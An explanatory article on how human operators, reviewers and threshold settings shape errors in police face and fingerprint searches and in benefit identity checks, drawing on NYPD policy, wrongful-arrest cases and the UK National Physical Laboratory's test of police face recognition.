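# Human error in biometric identification: operators, automation bias and the design of human review

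## How a biometric decision is made and where people take part

Biometric identification means recognising people by physical or behavioural traits, most often the face or fingerprints, and sometimes the voice or the way they walk. Computers now do most of the comparing. Police compare pictures of unknown suspects with arrest photographs, border gates compare travellers with their passports, and welfare agencies may ask for a selfie before they pay. In 2024, police in England and Wales ran 252,798 face searches on images gathered after an incident, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

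Software seldom makes a biometric decision by itself. Someone chooses the picture, and someone has set, perhaps years earlier, how similar two faces must be before the system reports them. Someone else reviews the results and decides whether to arrest, refuse or pay. Any of these people can introduce an error or catch one the software has made.

### From a face to a score

Face recognition software finds the face in an image and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. The World Bank's *About This Primer*, an introduction to identity systems, notes that a password either matches or doesn't, whereas two biometric samples are never identical. Light, angle and age change how a face looks in a photograph. The system therefore needs a threshold, a score above which it reports a match.

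As Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, an algorithm generally gives higher scores to pairs of pictures of the same person than to pairs of different people. Where the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds of mistake. Raising the threshold rejects more true pairs, and lowering it accepts more pairs of different people.

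Systems use such scores in two ways. In one-to-one verification, the software compares a probe image, here a picture of the person claiming an identity, with a single stored record. The Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK One Login*, describes how this works in the British government's sign-in service. The user records a selfie video, a contractor's software compares a still from it with the photo in the user's passport or driving licence, and the contractor sends the result to the government.

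A one-to-many search starts without a claimed identity. The software compares the probe with every record in a reference database and usually returns a candidate list, the most similar records in order of score. A maximum length and a score threshold can limit the list. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, points out that without a threshold the system returns candidates even when the person in the picture has no record in the database, so all of them are wrong.

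### A police search, from camera still to arrest

Suppose a shop camera films a robbery in New York, and the detective has an image of the suspect's face but no name. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) set out its procedure for such cases in a 16-step order, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), and in a revised policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). Both documents specify who should judge what, but they don't show how well people make those judgments.

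The detective first decides whether to request a search and which stills to send. A specialist in the department's face recognition unit confirms that the purpose is authorised, then either selects the probe image from those stills or rejects them as too poor and invites the detective to send others. The specialist runs the search against a repository of arrest and parole photographs, and the software returns a pool of candidates.

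The specialist then compares each candidate with the probe by eye, checking features such as the ears, hairline, scars and tattoos, and decides whether anyone on the list is a possible match. The US Department of Justice has likewise advised police agencies to look through the top candidates before focusing on one. Colleagues in the unit review the specialist's choice, and a supervisor then approves it, sends the specialist back to work, or has the unit report a negative result. In England and Wales, a trained operator also reviews the list before an investigating officer takes over, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government guide.

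If the supervisor approves, the detective receives a report naming a possible match, with a notice that the match alone does not amount to probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest in the United States. Before an arrest can be made, the detective must look for corroboration, meaning evidence that does not derive from the match, and judge when there is enough of it.

In 2020 the face unit ran a background check on the candidate before the peer review. Under the 2026 policy, the detective who asked for the search does this instead. The older order showed the person comparing the faces facts about the candidate's past, which could cause contextual bias, the influence of irrelevant facts on a comparison. A criminal record also cannot distinguish the right candidate from the wrong ones, because everyone in the repository has an arrest or parole photograph. Proof that a candidate was in another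 city on the day of the crime would be more useful, because it could rule that candidate out.

Job titles are a poor guide to who does what along this route. Four roles are worth keeping apart:

- The operator submits the image and runs the search.
- The reviewer checks what the system returns, often with little training in comparing faces.
- The examiner is a specialist, trained to compare faces or fingerprints feature by feature.
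- The investigator takes the result as a lead and builds or drops the case.

The NYPD's "facial recognition investigator" is both an operator and a reviewer. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (LASD) glossary, *Definitions and Terms as Defined by LACRIS*, defines a "facial reviewer" as someone who has completed training in facial comparison, which is more than many organisations require.

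OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from a US forensic science body, divides facial comparison into three levels of rigour. Assessment is the quick look at a checkpoint, often with no record kept. Review is more careful and is used for investigative leads. Examination is the most rigorous, is often meant to support testimony in court, and should be verified by a second examiner. The comparison that starts a police inquiry is normally a review, whoever carries it out.

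### A benefit claim, from selfie to payment

People in California apply for unemployment benefits through the Employment Development Department (EDD). Many who apply online no longer show their faces to verify their identity. A company named Socure first compares the details they type in with other data, and EDD (2026) reports that over 80% of customers complete verification within seconds.

Claimants whose identity is still in doubt after this check may go on to ID.me, a private identity company. According to EDD's *Identity Verification for Unemployment*, the claimant enters a Social Security number, takes a selfie and uploads a picture of an identity document. A one-to-one verification then compares the selfie with the document photo. Unlike the probe image in the police search, the selfie is taken by the claimant, typically alone, with a phone and in whatever light there is.

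If ID.me needs more proof of identity, the claimant joins a video call with a "trusted referee" and must produce two primary documents, such as a passport and a driving licence, or one primary and two secondary ones. Wyoming Unemployment Insurance's *What is a Trusted Referee video call?* describes the same step in another state, where the claimant uploads the documents, waits, shows the originals to the camera and answers a few questions. The referee has to judge whether the documents are genuine and belong to the person on the screen. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, require identity services to train referees in comparing faces and to test them again every year.

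A claimant who still cannot verify their identity online can apply by phone, fax or mail. EDD may also ask for two documents, one of them with a photograph, which must arrive within ten calendar days of the date on its request unless the claimant asks for more time. When the online tools fail, EDD staff review the information and make the final determination. A claimant who does not satisfy them gets a notice of disqualification and has to appeal. A claimant who passes returns to the application, and the state must still find the claim eligible before it pays.

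### Counting the machine's errors

The simplest error rates are calculated per comparison. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that score below it. For one-to-one verification, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better.

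A one-to-many search needs different measures because it involves a comparison with every record in the database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people present in the database that return the right record; the rest are misses. As the National Physical Laboratory defines them, FPIR depends on the size of the database and the threshold, and TPIR depends on both of these and the length of the candidate list, so a figure for either rate means little unless these details are reported with it.

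The two families of rates are easy to confuse, and the confusion flatters the machine. Take a system with a false match rate *f* of 1 in 10,000 and search it for someone who is not among its *N* = 10,000 records. If the comparisons were independent of one another, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1 - (1 - f)^N = 1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Real comparisons are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why a search needs a higher threshold than a verification to give the same protection. NIST allows a false positive in 1 of every 1,000 one-to-many searches. By the same rough arithmetic, a system searching a database of 10,000 could meet that limit only with a false match rate near 1 in 10 million, even though the limit looks laxer than the one NIST sets for single comparisons.

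### Why a score is not a probability

A similarity score is a number on the algorithm's own scale, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores depend on the algorithm and that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so two products can give the same pair of photographs quite different scores. Loose wording, such as the World Bank's description of scores as a "level of confidence" that two samples match, encourages readers to treat them as probabilities.

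The probability that two pictures show the same person also depends on information outside the pictures, so better calibration would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a score is 10,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. At a passport gate where 99 travellers in 100 are who they claim to be, the odds of a true match are 99 to 1 before the comparison, and the score raises them to 990,000 to 1. Suppose the same score goes to a man in a police database of a few thousand people, when the robber on the film could be any of a million residents and nothing else points to him. The odds that he is the robber rise from about 1 to a million to about 1 to 100, so he is almost certainly the wrong man.

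Software can correctly find that two faces are alike and still produce a false identification, and twins are the extreme case. NIST gives them as an example of a false positive that a manual review should catch before a service turns an applicant away.

### Measuring the person who checks

Reviewers make the same two kinds of mistake as the software, and a single accuracy figure hides which kind. Researchers therefore borrow two measures from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. Call it a hit when a reviewer says "same" to a pair of pictures of one person, and a false alarm when the reviewer says "same" to a pair showing two people. Then

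$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\,]$$

where *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

The reviewer's decisions can be modelled in much the same way as the machine's. Each pair gives the reviewer some impression of likeness, which is stronger on average for same-person pairs. The impressions from same-person and different-person pairs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves and measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, c, is the reviewer's own threshold for saying "same", measured from the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means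 the reviewer leans towards "same", and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards "different".

Suppose a reviewer correctly says "same" for 80% of matching pairs (hits) and wrongly says it for 20% of non-matching pairs (false alarms). The reviewer's d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c, which measures bias toward either answer, is 0. Later the same reviewer scores 88% hits and 30% false alarms. The z-scores are now 1.175 for hits and −0.524 for false alarms, so d′ is 1.70, almost unchanged, while c has fallen to −0.33. The hit rate rose because the reviewer now says "same" more often, which someone who looked only at hits would mistake for better judgment.

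The shift can harm people on a candidate list. If this reviewer compares the picture with 20 candidates, none of them the person shown, and each comparison is a separate judgment, the expected number of wrong acceptances rises from four to six.

### Deciding with a machine and supervising one

Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. A person may act on a wrong output, as when a reviewer accepts the wrong candidate because the system ranked it first. A person may also fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer lets an impostor through because the gate showed a green light. Even careful reviewers can make both errors. A reviewer who has seen the system get it right a thousand times has some reason to trust it, but it is hard to know how much that trust should count against a doubt about the face on the screen. In the terms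 just defined, the system's output might shift a reviewer's criterion, reduce their sensitivity, or both.

How much room there is for either form depends on the person's job. Some people decide with a machine's help. The New York specialist, for example, receives a list, and the detective gets a name only after a person has picked one. Others supervise a machine whose decision stands unless someone steps in. Edakoth and colleagues write that people who work with face recognition typically have this supervisory role, reviewing matches the algorithm has already made, often without standard training in the task. They call this work sequential because the person cannot begin until the software has finished. The alternative is for the person and the software to work separately and for someone to combine their answers afterwards, so that the reviewer judges without seeing the machine's answer.

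Supervision also limits which errors people see. In the online route for the California claim, a referee or an official becomes involved when the automated checks have not settled the matter. A genuine claimant whom the software rejects can therefore reach someone who can correct the error, though perhaps after weeks without money, while an impostor whom it accepts may meet nobody at that stage. The police search has the opposite gap, because people look hard at the candidates the system returns but do not see the records it leaves out. If the robber's own record is in the database but missing from the list, every candidate they review is the wrong person.

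## Choosing, cropping and editing the image that is searched

The picture used in a search strongly affects whether the right record reaches the candidate list. According to an affidavit made available by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, people shape a police search at several points before the software compares any faces. They first choose the picture, then choose the database, edit the picture and pick the algorithm.

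### What the camera leaves to work with

A shop camera running at 25 frames a second records 250 stills of a robber who stays in view for ten seconds. In many of them he will be looking down, moving or half hidden by a shelf. The still that best shows him taking the money may be a bad one to search with, because the software works best on a sharp, evenly lit face turned towards the camera. If other people are in the frame, someone also has to decide which face is his and crop the picture to it. If they crop to the wrong face, the software can match it correctly and still identify a bystander.

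Specialists measure the resolution of a face by counting the pixels between the centres of the eyes. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites advice from OSAC that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels, and that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. Many security cameras capture far fewer. An adult's eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a view six metres wide puts about 20 pixels between them. If the person's head is turned by 45 degrees, about 14 remain. Enlarging the crop afterwards does not help, because the computer estimates the new pixels from the old ones.

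People can also lose detail that the camera recorded. In November 2023 an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, watched security footage of a man who had allegedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's. According to a later lawsuit, summarised in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the officer photographed the screen with his phone instead of copying the footage. The photos were low-resolution and showed the face at an angle and partly in shadow. The restaurant's manager recognised the man as a regular customer, so footage of earlier visits might have included a better picture, but investigators never looked for it.

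An investigator checked the phone photos against jail booking pictures and the sex offender registry and found no match. Weeks later he sent them out to be searched elsewhere, and one search returned Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away, with what a police report called 93% confidence. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. The 93% was a score for the similarity between two pictures, one of which was a photo of a screen. Searching each additional database also adds more strangers whom a poor image might resemble.

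### What blur and low resolution do to the scores

The software makes very few mistakes on good pictures. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind the UK's Police National Database, the right record came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches against about 180,000 images. The probe images had about 200 pixels between the eyes, ten times as many as the shop camera's image, and every face had to be in focus.

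Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, measured how search results change as the quality of the searched image falls. They took a large set of arrest photographs, used each person's most recent one as the probe and put the older ones in the database. Then they blurred or shrank the probes in steps and repeated the searches with three open-source algorithms. Match scores between photographs of the same person fell, while scores between photographs of different people hardly changed.

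This matters because a search is a contest. Call the score of the person's own record $s_0$ and the scores of the $N$ strangers in the database $s_1$ to $s_N$. A stranger heads the list whenever

$$\max(s_1, \dots, s_N) > s_0.$$

Suppose that with a clear probe the robber's record scores 0.80 and the most similar stranger's scores 0.35. Blur might lower the robber's score to 0.33 and leave the stranger's at 0.35. The stranger now ranks first, although he looks no more like the robber than before.

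With one of the algorithms, the top match was the wrong person in more than 1% of searches for women at the heaviest blur, and in more than 10% when the researchers had shrunk the face image from 224 pixels square to 28. The gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between African-American and white subjects. Bhatta and colleagues call these errors false positive identifications, but everyone they searched for was in the database, so the figures are closer to miss rates for a one-name candidate list than to the FPIR defined earlier. The test was also easier than police work because the researchers had aligned the faces in advance, whereas software in real use must first find the face in the poor image.

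The list the operator sees depends on whether the system applies a threshold. In the example, searching with the blurred picture of the robber returns a list headed by a stranger if there is no threshold, and an empty list if the threshold is 0.5. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on clear pictures and then searched with degraded ones. As quality fell, the system eventually recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the database, while still rejecting nearly everyone who was not. An empty list may therefore mean only that the picture is bad, and a threshold chosen for good pictures may need retuning for poor ones.

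They also tried a method that needs no threshold. They ran ten separately trained copies of one algorithm and treated a person as present in the database only if all ten put the same record first. In a database of 12,926 men with one picture each, this recognised 99.9% of those present when the probe was clear, 78% when the face had about six pixels between the eyes and 28% when it had about five. When all ten copies agreed on a record for someone in the database, it was the right one at least 97% of the time.

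For men who were not in the database, though, all ten copies agreed on the same wrong man in about 6% of searches with clear pictures. The copies had the same design and training data and differed only in their starting values, so they may make some of the same mistakes. All the men in the test were Black. The damage to the pictures was artificial and applied one kind at a time, whereas street footage tends to combine blur with shadow, odd angles and compression.

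Reviewers cannot reliably match a face when the image is too poor for the software. Merino and colleagues asked 100 people to compare clear photographs with shrunken ones, using pairs chosen to be difficult. With 10 pixels between the eyes, people were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. With 5 pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time. Their confidence was still 77% at 10 pixels and 71% at 5. Training helps only to a limited extent. In an earlier experiment that Merino and colleagues review, forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best images to 45–54% on the worst.

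*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) links several wrongful arrests to the mistaken belief that surveillance pictures can be searched as accurately as mugshots. Laboratory tests may also overstate how accurately human reviewers perform in real investigations. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) notes that even the tests of professional facial examiners used better images than most police investigations have.

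### Sketches, lookalikes and borrowed features

In 2019 researchers at Georgetown Law described how some US police departments had dealt with pictures too poor to search. In their best-known example, a camera in a New York pharmacy filmed a man apparently stealing beer in April 2017. His face was partly hidden and badly pixelated, and the search produced nothing useful. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. From the new list they picked a man they thought matched the thief, and police arrested him. The same unit had used a photo of a New York Knicks basketball player to search for a man wanted for assault.

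The man police arrested may have taken the beer, but a suspect who resembles an actor does not necessarily resemble a candidate who also resembles that actor. Many algorithms treat a template as a direction in space and use the cosine of the angle between two templates as their similarity score. If the suspect and the candidate are each 60 degrees from the actor, each scores 0.5 against him. But the suspect and the candidate could be as much as 120 degrees apart, with a score of −0.5. In the Harrelson search, the suspect's resemblance to the actor was also only a detective's impression of a pixelated face.

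At least half a dozen departments allowed searches with artists' sketches. In a 2013 experiment, software searched 10,000 images with sketches and listed 200 candidates each time. The right person was on the list in only 4.1% to 6.7% of searches, compared with the 2% expected if the 200 had been picked at random. NIST got better results in 2014 with sketches by an artist who was looking at the mugshot, which a police artist cannot do, but the best algorithm still left the right record out of its top 50 in 73% of searches. A reviewer is poorly placed to catch a wrong candidate because they have only the sketch to compare with the photographs, and any feature the witness misremembered may be wrong in the sketch too.

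New York detectives also edited photographs. In one example from a police presentation, they searched Google for a Black male model and pasted his lips over a suspect's open mouth. They replaced suspects' closed eyes with someone else's open eyes, mirrored half a face to complete it, and merged pictures of two people who looked alike. In one case they used a copying tool to build a left cheek and an entire chin.

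Information theory sets a limit on what any of this can achieve. Let $X$ be the suspect's identity, $Y$ the original picture and $Z$ a version that someone has edited without any further evidence about who the suspect is. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rotating a picture or brightening it can still help, because an algorithm may struggle to use details that lie in shadow. It makes existing evidence easier to read. A pasted mouth has no evidence about the suspect to offer, and it brings in evidence about the model. As the NACDL affidavit explains, the software cannot tell which parts of the face belong to the person police are looking for, so it builds one template from both people.

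Mirroring invents the other half of the face, even though every pixel comes from the suspect. Real faces are not symmetrical, and mirroring can copy a mole on the left cheek onto the right. If the suspect had turned his head slightly, the completed face may also be too narrow or too wide.

People who used these techniques thought they worked. An NACDL presentation quotes one description of eye replacement as having produced "hundreds if not thousands of returns", with no need even to match the eye colour. But returns alone don't show that the edit helped, because a system that always supplies a list will supply one for almost any face it can process. Open eyes may help software line up a face, and this may sometimes outweigh the harm of using the wrong eyes. Testing this would require searching for people whose identity is already known, with and without the edit, and counting how often the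 right record came up.

ITPro's *NYPD 'abuses' facial recognition tech* reports that the New York police responded to the criticism by saying that officers had never arrested anyone on a match alone and that every lead needed further investigation. This defends what officers did after the search, but it does not explain why a list of people who look like Woody Harrelson should count as a lead.

### Rules on quality and editing

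Police guidance, like the New York procedure, mostly leaves it to someone's judgment whether a probe image is good enough. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents the police chiefs of large US cities, advises having an expert decide whether an image is suitable before anyone searches with it. OSAC's range of 64 to 128 pixels describes where software tends to do well and doesn't cover what to do with an image below it.

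The first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a face search, of a man named Williams in Detroit, involved poor judgment. Merino and colleagues recount that the three stills of the thief had few pixels on the face and that their quality was assessed as "poor". Michigan State Police still searched one of them against some 49 million images. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired driving licence photo ranked ninth on one list, but his current licence photo, which was also in the database, appeared on neither. Noticing this would have given the analyst good reason to doubt the lead, because if Williams were the thief, the still should have resembled more than one of his photos. The analyst noted the poor quality but found several features that seemed consistent and chose Williams.

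A numerical limit on image quality would be harder to ignore than a note in the file that the image is "poor", and it would give the operator a reason to stop. Bhatta and colleagues point out that software can easily estimate both blur and face resolution, and that an agency could test its own algorithm on the kind of database it uses to find where accuracy collapses. The limit would apply only to that system and would not account for a face in deep shadow.

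The Georgetown researchers proposed a ban on pasting other people's features into probe images. They also wanted police to keep every version of a probe image and reviewers to compare candidates with the original, even when the edit changed only colour or pose. Comparing with the original protects the person on the candidate list most, because a reviewer who works from the edited picture may count lips pasted in from a model's photo as a point of agreement with the candidate.

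### The right face and the wrong man

A sharp, unedited photograph can still lead police to an innocent person if they are wrong about where it came from. Payne (2026) investigated such a case in Jacksonville in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, and Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes what happened. A man on the dating app Skout tried to arrange a meeting with an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl, and sent two photographs. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, and the search returned a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager.

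The search correctly identified the assistant manager as the man in the photographs, but a sex offender had copied them from his Facebook page. Police arrested and jailed the manager, and after he posted bail a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the lead officer had relied on the search instead of fully investigating the crime, but had not been dishonest.

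Two links have to hold before a picture like this identifies an offender. The face must belong to the person in the record, and the person in the picture must be the one who sent it. Leaving aside the odd chance that a man sends someone else's picture and the search still names him, the probability that police have the right man is

$$P(\text{right man}) = P(\text{face is his}) \times P(\text{sender is the person pictured}).$$

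If the first probability is 99.9% and the second is 50%, the answer is just under 50%. A better algorithm or a more skilled reviewer can improve only the first probability. People who use a dating app to approach children have an obvious reason to send somebody else's picture, so the second probability deserves attention from the start.

Footage of a robbery links a face to the crime, provided the operator crops the right person, but a photograph sent in a message links a face only to the account it came from. Checking whether the same picture already appears elsewhere online, or examining records of who had been using the account, would test that link, but comparing the face again would not.

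### Marking a fingerprint before the search

Fingerprint examiners have long decided what the computer searches for. A print from a crime scene is often partial, smudged or mixed up with the pattern of the surface beneath it. An examiner first decides which area is usable and which way up the finger was, then marks minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and records the position and direction of each. The system compares this arrangement with those in its reference database, most of which come from clean prints taken under supervision, and returns a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then compares the candidates with the crime-scene print by eye.

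Two competent examiners can mark the same print differently. A break in a ridge may be a real ending or a spot where the finger left no residue, and where the print is faint, one examiner may stop marking while another continues. Suppose each examiner marks 12 points, and the system searches millions of records and scores each by how many points agree. Nine of the first examiner's points are real, so the correct record scores 9 and the closest wrong record scores 6 by chance. Only six of the second examiner's points are real, so the correct record scores 6 and ranks below a wrong record that scores 7 by chance. Real scoring is more complex, but differences in marking can still produce different candidate lists from the same print and database.

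Software can also find the minutiae, but its results are repeatable, not necessarily correct, because it may mark the same false ridge ending every time. An examiner whose search returns nothing useful can mark the print again and repeat the search. This may bring up the finger that left the print, but it also gives other people's prints another chance to match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* notes that candidate lists often include very similar prints from other people, which carry a greater risk of false identification.

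Marking minutiae in a fingerprint is easier to check than pasting lips onto a face photo. Each mark is an examiner's judgment about something visible in the print, so a second examiner can look at the same spot and disagree.

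## Setting the match threshold and the number of candidates

Once someone has chosen the picture, the match threshold and the maximum length of the candidate list determine which records a reviewer sees. The operator can sometimes adjust these settings to suit the case, but sometimes a national body fixes the threshold for everyone, as British police chiefs did in 2024. They raised it after learning that the system falsely matched women and ethnic minorities more often, then lowered it again within weeks.

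### What each setting costs

A higher threshold keeps more strangers off the candidate list, but it also excludes the right record if that record scores below the threshold. A longer list is more likely to include the right record, but it also adds more strangers. If the right record ranks 14th, a list of 10 omits it, while a list of 50 includes it along with the records of 49 other people.

Cutting the candidate list from 200 names to 10 puts fewer innocent people in front of the reviewer. It does not change the false positive identification rate (FPIR), because a search counts as a false positive if even one stranger scores above the threshold. Longer lists also cause more human errors, and reviewers fail to reject a larger share of the wrong candidates that pass a strict threshold.

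### Why a larger database needs a higher threshold

Each record added to a database is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person in the picture. If *f* is the false match rate at a given threshold and *N* is the number of records belonging to other people, the expected number of false candidates per search is *N* × *f*. Take a false match rate of one in a million:

$$180{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.18 \qquad\qquad 19{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 19$$

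The National Physical Laboratory tested the UK's police algorithm on a database of 180,000 images. The Police National Database has about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, though POST puts the figure at over 16.5 million. With the same software and threshold, searching 19 million images instead of 180,000 would raise the average number of false candidates from 0.18 per search, or one in every five or six searches, to 19 per search. Getting back to 0.18 would take a threshold strict enough for a false match rate of about 1 in 106 million.

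This average holds whether or not the comparisons are independent, but false candidates are spread unevenly across searches. One blurred picture may produce dozens of them and the next picture none. The laboratory's 180,000 images came from about 116,000 people, so one lookalike with three arrests could take up three places on a list.

Database size also affects how long the list needs to be. Suppose a poor still gives the robber's own record a score that one stranger in a million would beat. Among 180,000 records, he will usually rank first. Among 19 million, about 19 strangers will rank above him, and a list of 10 will miss him. A force that enlarges its database therefore wants a higher threshold to limit false candidates and a longer list to include the right record. But the higher threshold may remove the record that the longer list would have included.

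### How often the wanted person is in the database

A threshold fixes how the system behaves when the person is in the database and how it behaves when the person is absent. It does not fix how often each happens. Imagine a system that returns the right record in 95% of searches for people who are in the database, and returns a wrong candidate in 5% of searches for people who are not. An agency runs 1,000 searches:

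| People searched for who are in the database | Right leads | False leads | Share of leads that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 760 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

Writing *p* for the share of searches where the person is in the database, *T* for the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and *F* for the FPIR, the last column is

$$\frac{(1-p)F}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

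All three rows use the same software and settings. For simplicity, the table counts one lead per search and ignores strangers who appear on a list with the right record.

Police seldom know *p*, because they don't know who they are searching for. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, and 57 of them (1.5%) gave a match or a lead (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, 2025). *p* may well be higher than 1.5%, because some of the other suspects were probably in the database but their pictures were too poor to find them. But if all the other searches had been for people who weren't in the database, an FPIR of 3% would have produced over 110 false leads alongside the 57 useful ones.

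The way police use the tool can change *p* even if the software stays the same. A force that searches only for suspected career burglars will often be looking for people it has arrested before. If it starts searching for everyone whom a doorbell camera films taking a parcel, more of the people it searches for will have no custody photograph, and a larger share of its leads will be false. British forces are searching more often. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which describes a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, gives a total of over 300,000 requests a year, up from around 250,000 in 2024.

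### The test of the UK police algorithm

In an evaluation dated October 2025, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the national database. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the tested version to 2020. The laboratory photographed 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets and added their reference pictures to 180,000 custody images, which it had balanced to include about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women). It then ran 3,513 searches with the person's record in the database and 3,914 without it.

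| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

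At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the high figure for Black subjects comes almost entirely from women. These errors put at risk the people in the database who resemble the woman in the probe image, rather than the woman herself. Most of those people belong to the same group as she does.

Ratios between groups can mislead when comparing thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 made searches far safer for Black people, cutting the share that returned a false candidate from 51.0% to 5.5%. But the rate for White subjects fell almost to zero, so the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about four to more than a hundred.

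The laboratory also estimated the demographic makeup of the false top candidates if the people searched for resembled the people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the false top candidates, though they accounted for about 7% of arrests in the data it used. Black women would make up 9%, compared with 1% of arrests, and White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

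A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives but created a different disparity, in how often the system found the right record. It did so in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects, with Black men lowest at 83.0%. At this setting, fewer innocent people appear on candidate lists, but more crimes go without a lead, particularly where the suspect is Black.

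The benefit of a stricter threshold depends on how often the wanted person is in the database (*p*). Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the true match rate by 1.6 percentage points and the false positive rate by 2.5 points. If the wanted person is in the database in one search out of ten, 1,000 searches at the higher threshold lose one or two correct leads and avoid about 22 false ones. If the person is there in eight searches out of ten, the same change loses about 13 correct leads and avoids five false ones. A police chief choosing between these thresholds therefore needs an estimate of *p* as much as a test of the software.

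These percentages are not estimates of the error rates in real police searches. The national database is about a hundred times the size of the test database, so a search of it at the same threshold should return false candidates more often. It is also unlikely to contain equal numbers of people from each group, which affects how many lookalikes it contains for each probe. Finally, the faces in the test were large and in focus.

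The true error rate at a threshold of 0.90 could be above zero, even though no errors were observed. As a rule of thumb, when *n* trials produce no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. That limit would be 0.08% for 3,914 independent searches, but the searches reused the same 401 people, and counting each person as one trial raises it to 0.7%.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

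The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK police forces, responded to the laboratory's early results by raising the threshold. The share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey cite in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change.

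Accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey write that police chiefs learnt of the bias in September 2024 and that the council reversed the higher threshold the following month. Biometric Update reports that, according to the inspectorate, the council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the setting later that month. *Biometrics*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hanson, 2025), dates the first findings to between March and October 2024 and says ministers heard of the bias in October. In both accounts of the reversal, the stricter setting lasted only weeks.

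The forces argued that the higher threshold made the results less useful. The council accepts in its documents that the change greatly reduced the bias, but it also records a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and complaints that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, adds that a trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and that police treat a match as intelligence and never as evidence. On this view, a low threshold gives trained people more possible matches to examine, and they can discard the wrong ones.

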